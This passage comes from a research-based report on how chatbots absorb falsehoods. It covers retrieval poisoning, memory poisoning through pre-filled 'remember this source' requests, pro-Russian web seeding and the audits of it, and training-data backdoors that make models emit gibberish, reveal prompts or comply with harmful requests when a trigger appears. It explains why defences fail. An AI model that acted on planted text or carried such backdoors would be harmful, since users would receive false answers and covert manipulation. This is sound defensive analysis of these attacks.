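| HotpotQA | 5,233,329 | 80% | 99% |
| MS MARCO | 8,841,823 | 83% | 91% |

A collection of 2.7 million texts offers little protection against five planted ones, because the model receives only the five passages that the retriever selects. When Zou and colleagues asked the poisoned system 1,000 other questions, the planted texts did not change any of the answers, so an operator who tested the system on a random sample of questions would probably not notice the attack.

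A program counted an attack as successful whenever the false answer appeared anywhere in the reply, which caused some errors. In one case, GPT-4 named the wrong composer of a musical "in an alternate universe" and then gave the right one, and the program counted this as a success. When the researchers checked the replies to Natural Questions by hand, the attack's success rate fell from 97% to 92% for GPT-4 and rose from 97% to 98% for PaLM 2.

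### A contest among five passages

In the tap water case, genuine passages compete with planted ones. Suppose a resident asks whether the town's water is safe to drink, and the retriever scores the available passages as follows (the numbers are illustrative).

| Passage | Score | Answer it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Planted page that repeats the question and reports contamination | 0.93 | Unsafe |
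| Water company's notice that the water meets every legal limit | 0.84 | Safe |
| Newspaper report on last month's clean test results | 0.80 | Safe |
| Council minutes about replacing a water main | 0.74 | None |
| History of the reservoir | 0.71 | None |
| Water company's price list | 0.69 | None |

Without the planted page, the model would receive the five honest passages, and the two that address the question would both support "safe". The planted page ranks first and pushes out the price list. Four honest passages remain, and only two of them contradict the planted page.

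If the stranger plants three such pages, the minutes and the history drop out as well, leaving the model with three passages reporting contamination and two reporting clean water. If the stranger plants five, all the fetched passages are planted and none contradicts the false claim.

Zou and colleagues tested this by varying how many of the five passages were planted. The table shows how often PaLM 2 gave the attacker's answer.

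| Planted passages out of five | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 54% | 44% |
| 2 | 76% | 64% | 65% |
| 3 | 84% | 78% | 84% |
| 4 | 90% | 88% | 93% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 99% |

When only one of the five passages is planted, competition from genuine passages cuts the attack's success by about half. PaLM 2 still followed the planted passage about half the time, compared with 20% for a model that picked a passage at random. With two planted passages out of five, the attack usually succeeded. The likely reason, as in the tap water example, is that a planted passage answers the question directly, while many genuine passages are only about the same subject. Even without an attack, the system answered 30% of the Natural Questions incorrectly or not at all.

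### Tests closer to real products

Zou and colleagues also tried the attack on more complex systems. They built a chatbot that drew on some 21 million Wikipedia passages, and the attack succeeded between 94% and 100% of the time. Two improved retrieval methods, which assess whether the fetched passages are relevant, reduced the rate to between 73% and 87%. The reduction was limited because a planted text, though false, is highly relevant to the question.

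The attack was least successful against an agent, a system in which the model writes its own search queries and can search several times before it answers. The success rate fell to between 52% and 72%, probably in part because the agent's queries may not match the question the attacker prepared for.

Later work has reduced the number of texts an attacker must plant and widened what the attack can do. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) presents CorruptRAG, which plants only one text per question and still outperformed earlier attacks in the paper's experiments. In their survey of misinformation, Wei and colleagues describe attacks that still work when users rephrase the question, and others that push a model towards a viewpoint instead of a single wrong fact. Some target automated fact-checkers, which retrieve evidence in the same way as chatbots and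 so can also confirm a false claim.

In all of the PoisonedRAG experiments, the researchers put their texts straight into the collection. An attacker on the open web would have to get a page ranked above established sites in a search engine's results, for a question that people really ask. On Wikipedia, editors might undo a false edit before anyone retrieved it. Zou and colleagues argue that attackers can overcome these obstacles, citing a conservative estimate that an attacker could tamper with 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents. Still, their experiments measure what happens once the texts are in the collection, and only audits of live chatbots can show how often attackers get them there.

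### Defences against a plain false claim

Many proposed defences detect planted text by its unusual features, but a well-written falsehood has few. One such defence measures perplexity, which is high when a language model assigns the wording a low probability, as it does with machine-made gibberish. Zou and colleagues found that this test could not catch their planted texts without also flagging a large share of honest ones, because GPT-4 had written the false statements and they read just as smoothly. Removing duplicates had no effect, because each planted text was worded differently.

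Rewording the user's question before the search is meant to keep a planted page from being retrieved, since a page that repeats the original wording should then score lower. In the tests, this reduced the attack's success rate from 97% to 87% on Natural Questions and from 91% to 79% on MS MARCO. The drop was small because retrievers match on meaning, which rewording doesn't change.

A system can also fetch more passages, so that genuine ones outnumber the planted ones. On HotpotQA, the attack's success rate fell from 99% to 41% when the system fetched 50 passages and the attacker had planted five. This was the most effective of these defences, but processing 50 passages takes more computing power than processing five, and an attacker can respond by planting more.

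**Agreement across passages.** The system could instead answer from each passage separately and take the most common answer. In the tap water example, a single planted page would lose by two votes to one, but three planted pages would win by three to two. Counting votes works only if the passages are independent, and one person can publish under many names. Similar wording doesn't prove cheating, since honest newspapers often print the same agency report. On an obscure or very recent subject, there may be no honest pages to count.

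**Source ranking** gives more weight to sources with a good record, so the water company's notice would count for more than an unknown website. An attacker then has to get the claim onto a trusted site, for instance by editing Wikipedia, or by commenting on a newspaper article if the system doesn't distinguish comments from reporting. An employee could add the false document to a company's private collection. Ranking can also lead to false answers when nobody is attacking. If the water really were contaminated and the water company denied it, a system that favoured official sources would repeat the denial rather than the findings of a blogger who had the water tested.

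**Showing citations** lets readers check an answer against its sources, which works fairly well against planted instructions. If hidden text makes the model add a false warning to a newspaper article, a reader who opens the article will see that the warning isn't there. Citations don't expose a planted claim, because the cited page does contain the falsehood. They may also lend the answer authority. Greshake and colleagues warned that citations could lead users to rely too heavily on a chatbot, and found that Bing Chat, under a planted instruction, might search for further evidence to support the claim it was told to make.

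*RevPRAG* (2024) proposes detecting poisoned answers by examining the model's activations (the internal numbers it computes while producing a reply) rather than the text. Such a detector would have to distinguish planted falsehoods from accurate passages that contradict the model's training, such as news that a company has a new chief executive. False alarms on these passages would undermine one of the main reasons for using retrieval, which is to give the model recent information.

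These defences rely on substitutes for truth, such as fluent wording, the number of sources that agree, reputation or the model's prior knowledge, rather than checking whether the claim is true. With enough effort, an attacker can imitate or outnumber each of them. The defences can still be worth having because they make an attack more difficult. For example, getting three convincing sources to report contaminated water is harder than putting up one page.

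### Instructions that persist in memory

A planted page affects an answer only when the system fetches it. Many assistants also have a memory. The software saves facts and preferences from one conversation, such as a request for formal replies, and adds them to the model's input in later ones. An attacker who gets an entry into this memory can influence answers long after the user has left the page it came from.

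Greshake and colleagues demonstrated this in 2023 with a test application built on GPT-4 with a simple store for notes. A planted instruction told the model to save part of that instruction in the notes. The researchers then reset the application, and it behaved normally until the user asked it to look up their last conversation. The model read the note and came under the attacker's control again, though the only effect in this harmless test was that it talked like a pirate.

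Companies have since used the technique commercially. Microsoft (2026) describes "Summarize with AI" buttons on business websites. Clicking one opens the user's assistant with a request already filled in, to summarize the page, as the user expects, but also to remember the company as a trusted source. Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers examined links to AI assistants in email traffic and found about 50 different requests of this kind from 31 companies, in fields that included health and finance. All were real businesses rather than criminals. Ready-made tools for adding such buttons are freely available.

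Microsoft gives the hypothetical example of a finance director who clicks one of these buttons on a blog and forgets about it. Weeks later, the director asks the assistant to compare suppliers, and it strongly recommends the company that planted the entry. The new conversation and the pages fetched for it may look entirely normal. Taking down the blog would not help, because the entry is stored in the director's account.

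Microsoft's figures are strong evidence that companies are trying this, but weak evidence on whether it works. They count attempts, and do not show how many people clicked, how many assistants saved the entry or whether any recommendation changed as a result. The effect varied between assistants and over time, and Microsoft reports that it could no longer reproduce several behaviours it had observed earlier.

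The method also gets around the separation of instructions from data. When the user clicks the button, the request arrives as the user's own message rather than as text from an outside page, and an assistant is supposed to follow its user. A filter can look for words such as "remember" and "trusted source" in links that open an assistant, and Microsoft gives security teams searches that do this. But a user who sincerely wants an assistant to remember a favourite newspaper as a trusted source may use the same words.

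The planted entry particularly undermines source ranking, because it changes how much the assistant trusts a source. Microsoft points out that an assistant told to trust a website may also trust the comments that strangers leave there. A company that wanted only to advertise itself could thereby make it easier for someone else to plant a false health claim.

Memory poisoning resembles a conventional intrusion more closely than planting text on one's own website does. A third party who adds an entry to someone's saved memory has changed a stored record without that person's informed consent, even though the person's own click delivered the change.

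Users can inspect the memories their assistant has saved. Microsoft advises them to read through these memories and delete any they don't recognise, and to check where a link leads before clicking. Reviewing memories works if users know that the memory exists and can spot a planted entry that looks like an ordinary preference. Microsoft also suggests asking the assistant to explain a doubtful recommendation and give references. This may expose the planted entry, but that entry will also be in the assistant's input when it writes the explanation, so a convincing answer doesn't prove that the memory is free of planted text.

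## Propaganda seeded on the web: what tests of deployed chatbots show

Several research groups suspect that pro-Russian publishers put false claims on the web in bulk so that chatbots will pick them up, a practice called web seeding or LLM grooming. To test whether it works, researchers ask chatbots about stories already known to be false and measure how often the answers repeat them. The rates range from 5% to about 70%, and much of that variation comes from differences in the questions asked.

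### What the Pravda network publishes, and why

The best-known suspected source of seeded propaganda is the Pravda network, a collection of websites and social media accounts unrelated to the Russian newspaper Pravda. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) put its size at 150 sites, about 40 of them in Russian with web addresses that refer to regions of Ukraine. By April 2026 it had 370 sites, 286 of them active, according to figures Euronews (2026) took from NewsGuard, a US company that rates news sites. The network copies material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers and translates it in bulk, rather than producing its own stories.

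The American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, estimates that the network publishes at least 20,000 articles every 48 hours, according to Baltic Sentinel's *The Kremlin Has Infiltrated Western Chatbots, Including ChatGPT*. That is more than 3.6 million a year. Few people seem to read them. The Decoder cites traffic data showing that one of the sites gets fewer than 1,000 visitors a day.

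The sites and their output are public, but their purpose is an inference. Since so few people visit them, they may be meant for the programs that collect text for search engines and language models. The American Sunlight Project's researchers, who coined the term "LLM grooming", write only of a "potential intent" in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*. Baltic Sentinel turned this into a claim that the articles are explicitly designed to manipulate AI.

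Baltic Sentinel also reports that John Mark Dougan, a pro-Russian propagandist, told Russian officials in 2024 that promoting Russian narratives could influence AI systems worldwide. His remark shows that the idea was circulating, but not that the network's owners are acting on it. Automated copying is cheap, so the owners could also want search traffic or large numbers to show a sponsor.

### NewsGuard's audits of 2024 and 2025

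In June 2024, NewsGuard tested ten chatbots with nearly 600 prompts about 19 false stories (Sankaran, 2024, *Top AI chatbots are beginning to spew Russian propaganda, report warns*). The stories were linked to a different Russian network, whose websites pose as local newspapers. In neutral prompts, NewsGuard asked for the facts; in leading prompts, it treated the story as true and asked for more; and in "malign actor" prompts, it openly sought disinformation.

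NewsGuard labelled an answer "Misinformation" if it stated the false story with authority and "Repeats with Caution" if it repeated it with a disclaimer. An answer that debunked the story or declined to discuss it counted as "No Misinformation". The chatbots repeated the propaganda in about a third of their answers. Several stated as fact the false story that a Secret Service agent called Greg Robertson had found a wiretap at Donald Trump's Florida residence.

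The malign prompts make this figure hard to use as a measure of web seeding. A chatbot could comply with a user who wants disinformation even if no Russian website had ever reached its training data or search results.

NewsGuard's March 2025 audit used 15 false stories that the Pravda network itself had spread between April 2022 and February 2025. It again covered ten chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Mistral's Le Chat. The chatbots repeated the false claims in 33% of their answers. Baltic Sentinel adds that chatbots cited the network's pages 56 times. These citations are better evidence of seeding than the 33%, because the network copies its stories from elsewhere and a chatbot can pick them up from another site.

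Critics object to how NewsGuard obtained its figures. The company did not publish its full list of prompts or its rules for labelling answers. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* offers researchers access to prompts on request and mentions giving them "fresher" false stories to test. With fresh stories, researchers can run a similar test but cannot check the original one. NewsGuard also has a commercial interest in the result. Its *Two Data Filters Appear Able to Protect LLMs from Russian Infection* presents the company's own data as the remedy, reporting that the data removed every false claim from a model's answers to prompts that the ten leading chatbots failed one time in five.

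UTS (2025) later published an informal retest of two of NewsGuard's prompts, about claims that Ukrainian fighters burned an effigy of Trump and that President Zelenskyy banned Trump's social network. ChatGPT and Copilot called both stories false and linked to fact-checks. Two prompts are too few to prove much. But once someone has publicly debunked a story, a chatbot's search can find the correction, so publishing an audit may make its prompts less useful for later tests.

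### A test of the rival explanation

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, proposed the more ordinary explanation that chatbots cite such sites because of data voids, which are subjects on which reliable sources have published little or nothing. A search on such a subject returns whatever other sources exist, and the chatbot bases its answer on those.

In April 2025, researchers put 13 English prompts to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2. Five prompts came from NewsGuard's report, three concerned broad claims that reputable media had widely debunked, and five matched very specific claims on Pravda sites. These specific claims included names, figures or places and were too obscure for anyone to have debunked. The researchers asked each chatbot every question four times from Manchester and four times from Bern, which gave 416 answers.

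Only 21 answers (5%) supported a false claim, and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Four of those 34 used the Pravda link to support the false claim. About two thirds of the other 30 warned the reader about the site in some way, and the rest presented it among conflicting reports, which gives it some legitimacy.

Chatbots cited Pravda in 34 of 320 answers to narrow prompts, 14 in reply to NewsGuard's prompts and 20 in reply to the researchers' own. They cited it in none of the 96 answers about well-covered claims. Each prompt produced 32 answers, so this is good evidence that coverage matters, but it rests on only three well-covered claims.

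The explanation works less well for the 21 answers that supported false claims. Gemini gave 14 of them, while nearly all the citations of Pravda came from Copilot. Seventeen of the 21 did not rely on a Pravda link, so the study does not show where the falsehoods in them came from. The chatbot might have found the claim on another site, learned it in training or accepted it from the question. Alyukov and colleagues think it unlikely that the chatbots made the claims up, because several chatbots supported the same ones.

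They also argue that successful seeding would affect answers to every kind of prompt, not only narrow ones. That would be true of a campaign powerful enough to outweigh the mainstream press, but a moderately effective one would succeed mostly where planted pages have no honest ones to compete with. Maristany de las Casas (2025), in *Talking points*, describes LLM grooming as an attempt to target data voids, which would make the two explanations, grooming and data voids, parts of one process.

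Alyukov and colleagues answer that the Pravda network copies everything, whether or not Western media have covered it, and so does not appear to be aiming at voids. This is a fair argument about the network's aims but a weaker one about its effect, because a publisher of 10,000 articles a day will fill some voids without trying to.

### The tests of 2026

In June 2026, Ars Technica's *These LLMs are the best at resisting Russian propaganda* reported on a benchmark from the Institute of the Estonian Language, which the Estonian government sponsors. The institute tested 60 models with 75 questions in three languages, according to The Decoder's *How easily can Russian propaganda fool AI models?*. The questions covered 14 Russian narratives in neutral, biased and manipulative wording. Claude Opus 4.5 scored each answer from 1 to 5, where 1 meant that the answer repeated Russian talking points.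 Disinformation experts validated its scoring.

Anthropic's Claude models scored highest, ahead of models from Nvidia and Alibaba, and Mistral's ranked in the bottom third. The judge is also a Claude model, which is a reason for caution even with the experts' check. The benchmark also measures more than falsehood. Models score higher for not taking positions on subjects that Russia uses in its strategic narratives, so a model could lose marks for a political opinion that contains no factual error.

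*AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, July 2026) describes a study by the British think tank Demos of claims from a single source, the Foundation to Battle Injustice. The foundation presents itself as a human rights group, but Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late leader of the Wagner mercenary group, founded it, and the US and the EU have sanctioned it. The researchers took 50 claims from ten of its articles, including one that Ukraine uses the bodies of dead soldiers in meat products. They wrote prompts about these in English, German and French for models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and Mistral.

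Of the 3,000 responses, 16.6% endorsed the claims or treated them as a legitimate part of the debate. Another 30.9% discussed the subject without saying that the source was under sanctions, and 52% rejected or debunked the claims in some way.

Carl Miller, who led the research, attributes the result to what the models retrieve rather than to their training. In *AI Manipulation* (Miller, 2026), he notes that the models cited the foundation's content through 437 links, spread over many sites that make one source look like several. He adds that 98% of the foundation's pages that Demos examined allow AI crawlers to extract unlimited text, which he takes as a sign that someone configured them for machines.

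A hostile blog post, flyingpenguin's *Haversack of RAG*, disputes the last point. A common WordPress plugin adds that setting automatically, and Demos' own page about the report has it too. Because honest publishers use the same default, the setting does not show what the foundation intended. The post also argues that the test never distinguished answers retrieved from the web from answers recalled from training data. This is a gap in the design, though retrieval is the more likely source of the answers that include links.

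OpenAI objected that Demos had tested a model that the company offered only to developers, not in ChatGPT, and has since retired. Mistral also distinguished the raw model in the study from its finished product, which it said has built-in reasoning and context scanning. These differences limit what the figures show about the main consumer products, but the results are still relevant because other companies build applications on the models sold to developers.

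Consumer products have repeated Russia-linked falsehoods too. On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a fake video accusing the Senate candidate James Talarico of misconduct appeared online. Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated its claims, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. An invented event starts out in a data void because reliable sources have had no reason to write about it.

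The highest rates come from GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), which tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on data voids, subjects with little or no mainstream coverage. Claude repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-directed or Kremlin-aligned sites in 70% of 128 answers and Mistral in 71%. The count includes claims that are only contested. GDI also writes that the models "often" failed to rebut the claims, which suggests that some of the counted answers did rebut them.

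The similarity between the scores is more informative than their level. Claude models came first in the Estonian benchmark and Mistral's did badly, but in a data void the difference disappears, at least between these two models. When a narrative is well known, a model can draw on honest sources to contradict it. When the input contains only one side's pages, even a better model has little to work with, unless it treats the lack of other coverage as a warning.

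### Why the audits disagree

| Test | Subject of the questions | Answers counted as repeating the claims |
|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, June 2024 | 19 false stories, with some prompts openly seeking disinformation | About a third |
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | 15 stories spread by the Pravda network | 33% |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | 3 well-covered claims and 10 narrow ones | 5% |
| Demos, July 2026 | 50 claims from one sanctioned outlet | 16.6% |
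| GDI, October 2026 | Subjects with little or no mainstream coverage | 70% and 71% |

These tests used different products in different years, so the table does not show a trend. Much of the difference between their results probably comes from the subjects they asked about. Alyukov and colleagues found the effect of coverage within a single study, which used the same chatbots on the same date for every prompt. GDI chose only subjects where it had shown that a void existed.

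Coverage cannot be the whole explanation, because Alyukov and colleagues also included five of NewsGuard's prompts and still found a low rate. NewsGuard counted more kinds of answer as failures, and Alyukov and colleagues say it mixed claims that chatbots had repeated with claims that chatbots had flagged as disinformation. The choice of counting rule can change the result a great deal. Demos's figure would have been 47.5% if it had also counted the responses that left out the sanctions.

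Wording matters because a model trained to be helpful may accept a falsehood that the question takes for granted. According to flyingpenguin, NewsGuard confirmed to reporters at the Swiss newspaper NZZ that a chatbot only had to agree with the falsehood in the question to fail its test. Someone who has just read a rumour may well ask a leading question that assumes it is true. But nobody outside the chatbot companies knows how common such questions are, so Alyukov and colleagues want the companies to publish aggregated data on what people ask.

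**Language** may change the result in the same way as coverage does, because fact-checkers publish less in small languages. Re:Baltica's *Experiment* (2025) put four questions containing Kremlin messages to five free chatbots in Latvian and Russian. Grok used Kremlin propaganda sources most often, and Gemini was the most neutral. In the English test by Alyukov and colleagues, however, Gemini supported false claims more often than any other chatbot. Re:Baltica asked only four questions, so the difference may not be meaningful. In April 2026, NewsGuard found that Le Chat repeated false claims 50% of the time in English and 56.6% in French, as Euronews reported, but French is widely used, so this comparison is a poor test of whether chatbots do worse in small languages.

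**Web search** can improve or worsen a chatbot's results, because it can find a correction or a planted page. Without search, a chatbot has no information about events after its training except what the user supplies, so it could not have repeated the Talarico story unless the user supplied it. Between August 2024 and September 2025, companies gave their chatbots web access and made them refuse fewer questions. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports that both changes made the chatbots more useful and accurate for some prompts but also amplified misinformation. An audit that counts a refusal as a success will show worse results when a company makes its chatbot refuse less often.

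On this evidence, chatbots usually reject well-known propaganda but are much less reliable on claims that only propagandists have written about. None of the audits retested the chatbots with the seeded pages removed, so the results cannot show how many of the false answers the Pravda network caused.

### State media in ordinary training data

Propaganda can also reach a model without anyone intending it to. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) presents six studies of how government control of the media affects the text that models learn from. According to the project's website, the researchers first looked for state-coordinated media in open training datasets, then ran pre-training experiments, then audited commercial models, and finally compared countries.

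The researchers' main case was China. Chinese state-linked material appears in training data and can influence a model's responses. When the researchers asked commercial models the same questions in Chinese and English, the answers in Chinese were more positive about China's institutions and leaders.

To compare countries, the researchers asked GPT-5.5 questions about each country's politics in the country's own language and in English. They chose countries that are home to at least 70% of their language's speakers, so that text in the language would come largely from that country. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of US-based LLMs* gives the number of countries as 38, while UC San Diego's *Governments May Shape What AI Chatbots Say* gives 37. For each country, the researchers measured how often the answer in the local language was more favourable to those in power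 than the English answer. This happened more often in countries with less open media.

A comparison between countries cannot establish the cause by itself, because countries with closed media differ from others in many ways, including what their people believe and how much text they put online. The pre-training experiments help establish the cause because researchers can control what a model learns from. The comparison also measures how favourable answers are, and a favourable answer can be true. It therefore shows a slant in models' answers about governments, but not how often those answers are false.

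This influence is hard to call an attack. A government that runs a newspaper publishes on its own sites, mostly for its own citizens, and many governments did so long before chatbots existed. Developers collect the text so that their models can handle the language. Nobody breaks into a system or alters someone else's files, and nobody need be targeting the model. The researchers call this "institutional influence", a term that describes a property of a country's media rather than an act against a developer.

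A state could still start to do the same thing on purpose. Waight and colleagues conclude that states and powerful institutions now have more reason to use media control to try to shape what models say. The articles might look the same as in previous years, so a developer could not tell from the text alone that an ordinary newspaper had become part of a seeding campaign.

Blocking known state outlets would help only in part, because other sites, such as those in the Pravda network, copy their articles. Developers can filter planted documents out of the training data, but filtering cannot replace criticism that censorship kept from being published, such as the articles that journalists in Turkmenistan were unable to publish.

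## When the training data is altered: poisoned models that state falsehoods

Ordinary state media can slant a model just by being part of the text that developers collect for training. An attacker can try to slant a model deliberately by planting documents in that text, which is called data poisoning. If the attack works, the falsehood is stored in the model's weights, so blocking the attacker's website no longer helps.

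### How a planted document changes the weights

In pre-training, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token in a passage. The training procedure then computes an error, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A token with a low probability therefore produces a large error. To reduce the error, the procedure changes each weight slightly:

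new weight = old weight − step size × slope of the error for that weight

Suppose a planted document falsely states that a town's tap water is contaminated, and the model had given "safe" a much higher probability than "contaminated". The error is large, and training adjusts the model to make "contaminated" a little more probable in similar passages. An accurate document about the same town has the opposite effect, and the training procedure doesn't check which document is true.

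If all the documents on the subject were identical except for that one word, the total error would be lowest when

P("contaminated") = planted documents ÷ (planted documents + honest documents)

With 30 planted documents and 10 honest ones, the formula gives 75%. This is only a rough guide, because real documents differ in their wording and text about other towns also affects a model's answers. But it does show that the effect of a planted claim depends on how much honest text there is on the same subject.

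An attacker who poisons training data may want to make the model state a falsehood to anyone who asks about the subject, with no special wording in the question. Tian and Rizoiu (2026) study this kind of poisoning in *Misinformation Without Triggers*. Another attacker may want a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, such as an unusual string of characters. A developer who tests the model without the trigger will see nothing wrong. An attacker could also try to make the model worse at everything, perhaps to damage a competitor, but this spreads no particular falsehood and ordinary tests are likely to reveal it.

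### Medical misinformation for five dollars

The best-known test of planted falsehoods is a study by Alber, Yang and colleagues at New York University, published in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025. They simulated an attack on the Pile, a popular open collection of training text. The Pile includes sound medical material, but *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* (Artsi, Sorin and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 27.4% of its medical concepts come from unmoderated web sources.

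The team used AI to generate 150,000 medical articles within 24 hours, according to Tangermann, in *Poison the AI Well*. They then replaced part of the normal training text with misinformation. At the lowest dose, they replaced 1 million of 100 billion tokens with false claims about vaccines:

1,000,000 ÷ 100,000,000,000 = 0.00001 = 0.001%

This took 2,000 articles, which cost $5 to generate.

The researchers added the articles to the dataset themselves, but they also described how an attacker could get them there. According to NYU Langone, an attacker could hide a fake article in a web page's code, invisible to visitors, shortly before a crawler was due to collect the page. One of the team's examples was an invented study on the safety of opening a patient's skull without anaesthesia.

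Artsi and colleagues report that harmful answers to adversarial prompts rose by 4.8% at the 0.001% dose. Clinical reviewers judged harm without knowing which model had written each passage. A rise of 4.8% doesn't support the claim in the headline of Tangermann's article that "the whole thing becomes compromised". Patients don't usually write adversarial prompts, so the rise in normal use could be different. Even so, a small rise would matter in a chatbot that gives medical advice to millions of people, and the attack cost almost nothing.

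The poisoned models scored as well as clean ones on common medical benchmarks, probably because a benchmark averages over many subjects. If a test has 1,000 questions and five of them concern vaccines, a model that gets all five wrong loses only half a percentage point. Many benchmarks also ask the model to pick an answer from a list, which is a different task from writing advice.

Tian and Rizoiu found something similar with a general test of 14,042 questions. They trained one copy of a model on false statements about capital cities and another on the true versions. The copy trained on the false statements scored only 0.31 points lower, a gap that chance could explain.

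TechSpot reports that the New York team also tried and failed to repair the poisoned models by adjusting the prompts and by further training on instructions. It adds that the team warned of "incidental" poisoning from misinformation already widespread online. The training procedure does not distinguish between a false vaccine claim planted for the crawler and one its author believed.

### What the 250-document result means

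Researchers have usually measured the size of a poisoning attack as a share of the training data. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, for example, records the amount of poison in each study as a percentage. If an attack must poison a fixed percentage of the data, it becomes harder as models grow, because larger models train on more text.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that this assumption was wrong for the backdoors they tested. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained 72 models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion weights. They trained every size on about 20 tokens per weight, and the two smallest sizes also on half and double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned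 documents into the training text, each containing some ordinary text, then a trigger, then random tokens.

With 250 poisoned documents, models of every size produced gibberish after the trigger and wrote normally without it. With 100, the attack did not work. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens. The last column of this table shows how many documents an attacker would have needed if every model had required the same share of poisoned training data as the smallest one.

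| Weights | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed to keep a share of 0.0035% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 250 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | about 830 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 2,900 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 5,400 |

The largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but the extra text did not protect it from poisoning. This suggests that larger models are about as hard to poison as smaller ones, while attackers have more places to plant a document.

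Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with two other backdoors. One made a model switch from English to German after the trigger. The other, planted during fine-tuning (further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples), made the model comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present. Its success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the researchers raised the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000.

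It would be a mistake to conclude that 250 documents can make any chatbot repeat a chosen lie. All three behaviours depend on a trigger, and a trigger is normally a string that appears nowhere else in the training data. In the formula above, the number of honest documents is then zero however much clean text the developer adds, so nothing competes with the poison. (The failure with 100 documents shows that a model also needs enough examples to learn the behaviour at all.)

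A false claim about a real subject competes with honest documents about that subject, and a larger dataset contains more of them. Suppose a small dataset contains 50 honest documents about a town's water, and an attacker adds 250 false ones. The formula gives the false claim a probability of 250 ÷ 300, or 83%. A dataset 20 times larger might contain 1,000 honest documents, and the same 250 false ones would then give the claim a probability of 250 ÷ 1,250, or 20%. These numbers are invented, but they show why a fixed number of poisoned documents that is enough to implant a trigger may not be enough to implant a false belief.

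The New York study is consistent with this. It used 2,000 documents about vaccines, a subject that many unpoisoned documents already cover, and found a modest increase in harmful answers. In the study by Souly and colleagues, 250 documents with a trigger had a dramatic effect. The two studies differ in too many other ways for the comparison to prove the point. For a subject that almost nobody writes about, the number of unpoisoned documents might stay close to zero in any dataset, and a false claim might then behave more like a trigger. Souly and colleagues did not test this. They describe their backdoors as a narrow subset and leave open whether more complex behaviour needs more data.

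The researchers also did not give their pre-trained models any safety training. They state that they have not demonstrated a complete attack, from the planted document to the finished chatbot.

### Whether the falsehood survives safety training

In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested the step that Souly and colleagues left out. They trained models with up to 7 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, and then turned the models into chatbots with the kind of post-training that commercial developers use.

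The researchers tried to plant three backdoors and one false belief. The first backdoor, which made the model produce gibberish, survived the later training and worked up to 100% of the time. The second, which made the model reveal its prompt, also survived. The third, meant to make the model comply with harmful requests, did not measurably survive, although its trigger often made the model's replies incoherent.

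To plant false beliefs, Zhang and colleagues wrote 50 comparisons of facts and 50 of products, such as which of two brands makes the better printer. They wrote 50 questions for each comparison, 40 for the poisoned documents and ten for testing. After safety training, the poisoned models were consistently more likely than clean ones to favour the planted answer. When asked whether Texas is larger than California, one poisoned model answered that Texas is slightly smaller and gave invented areas for both.

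The false beliefs may have survived safety training when the jailbreak backdoor did not because safety training contains many harmful requests followed by refusals, which directly oppose such a backdoor. It probably contains nothing about the size of Texas. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the backdoor failed because their models were too weak to learn such a complicated pattern. An earlier study of "sleeper agents" by Hubinger and colleagues found that safety training did not remove backdoors, but they had planted theirs by fine-tuning models after pre-training. Souly and colleagues call the evidence on survival inconclusive.

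The belief result shows that safety training does not reliably remove a planted falsehood, but the conditions favoured the attacker. The dose was 100 million tokens, 100 times the lowest dose in the New York study. Zhang and colleagues tried smaller doses only for the gibberish backdoor, which still worked at 0.001%. They also wrote their documents as conversations between a user and an assistant, which carry over to a chatbot more directly than news articles would. They counted the attack as successful when the model gave the false sentence a higher probability than the true one, which is easier to achieve than making the model write the false sentence unprompted.

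They argue that an attacker could reach 0.1% through Wikipedia alone, which made up 4.3% of the dataset they used. Zou and colleagues cite an estimate that attackers could alter 6.5% of Wikipedia, which would poison nearly 0.3% of the dataset. But to reach 0.1%, an attacker would have to tamper with at least a third of the pages counted as vulnerable, and editors would probably notice an operation of that size.

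In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) point out that attackers can also plant text through comment sections and other public discussion pages, where anyone can add to someone else's website. They also developed HalfLife, a method for estimating how much planted text remains after a crawler collects the pages and the developer cleans the data. Some of the text may be lost in these steps, so an attacker who posts 250 comments can't assume that all 250 will reach the model.

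### What a model does with a false belief

Most of these studies asked the model about the planted fact or examined what it wrote on the subject. But people also use models for tasks where a fact is only one of several things that matter, such as writing a briefing or choosing between options. Tian and Rizoiu therefore built a game to measure whether a falsehood the model has learned also affects its decisions.

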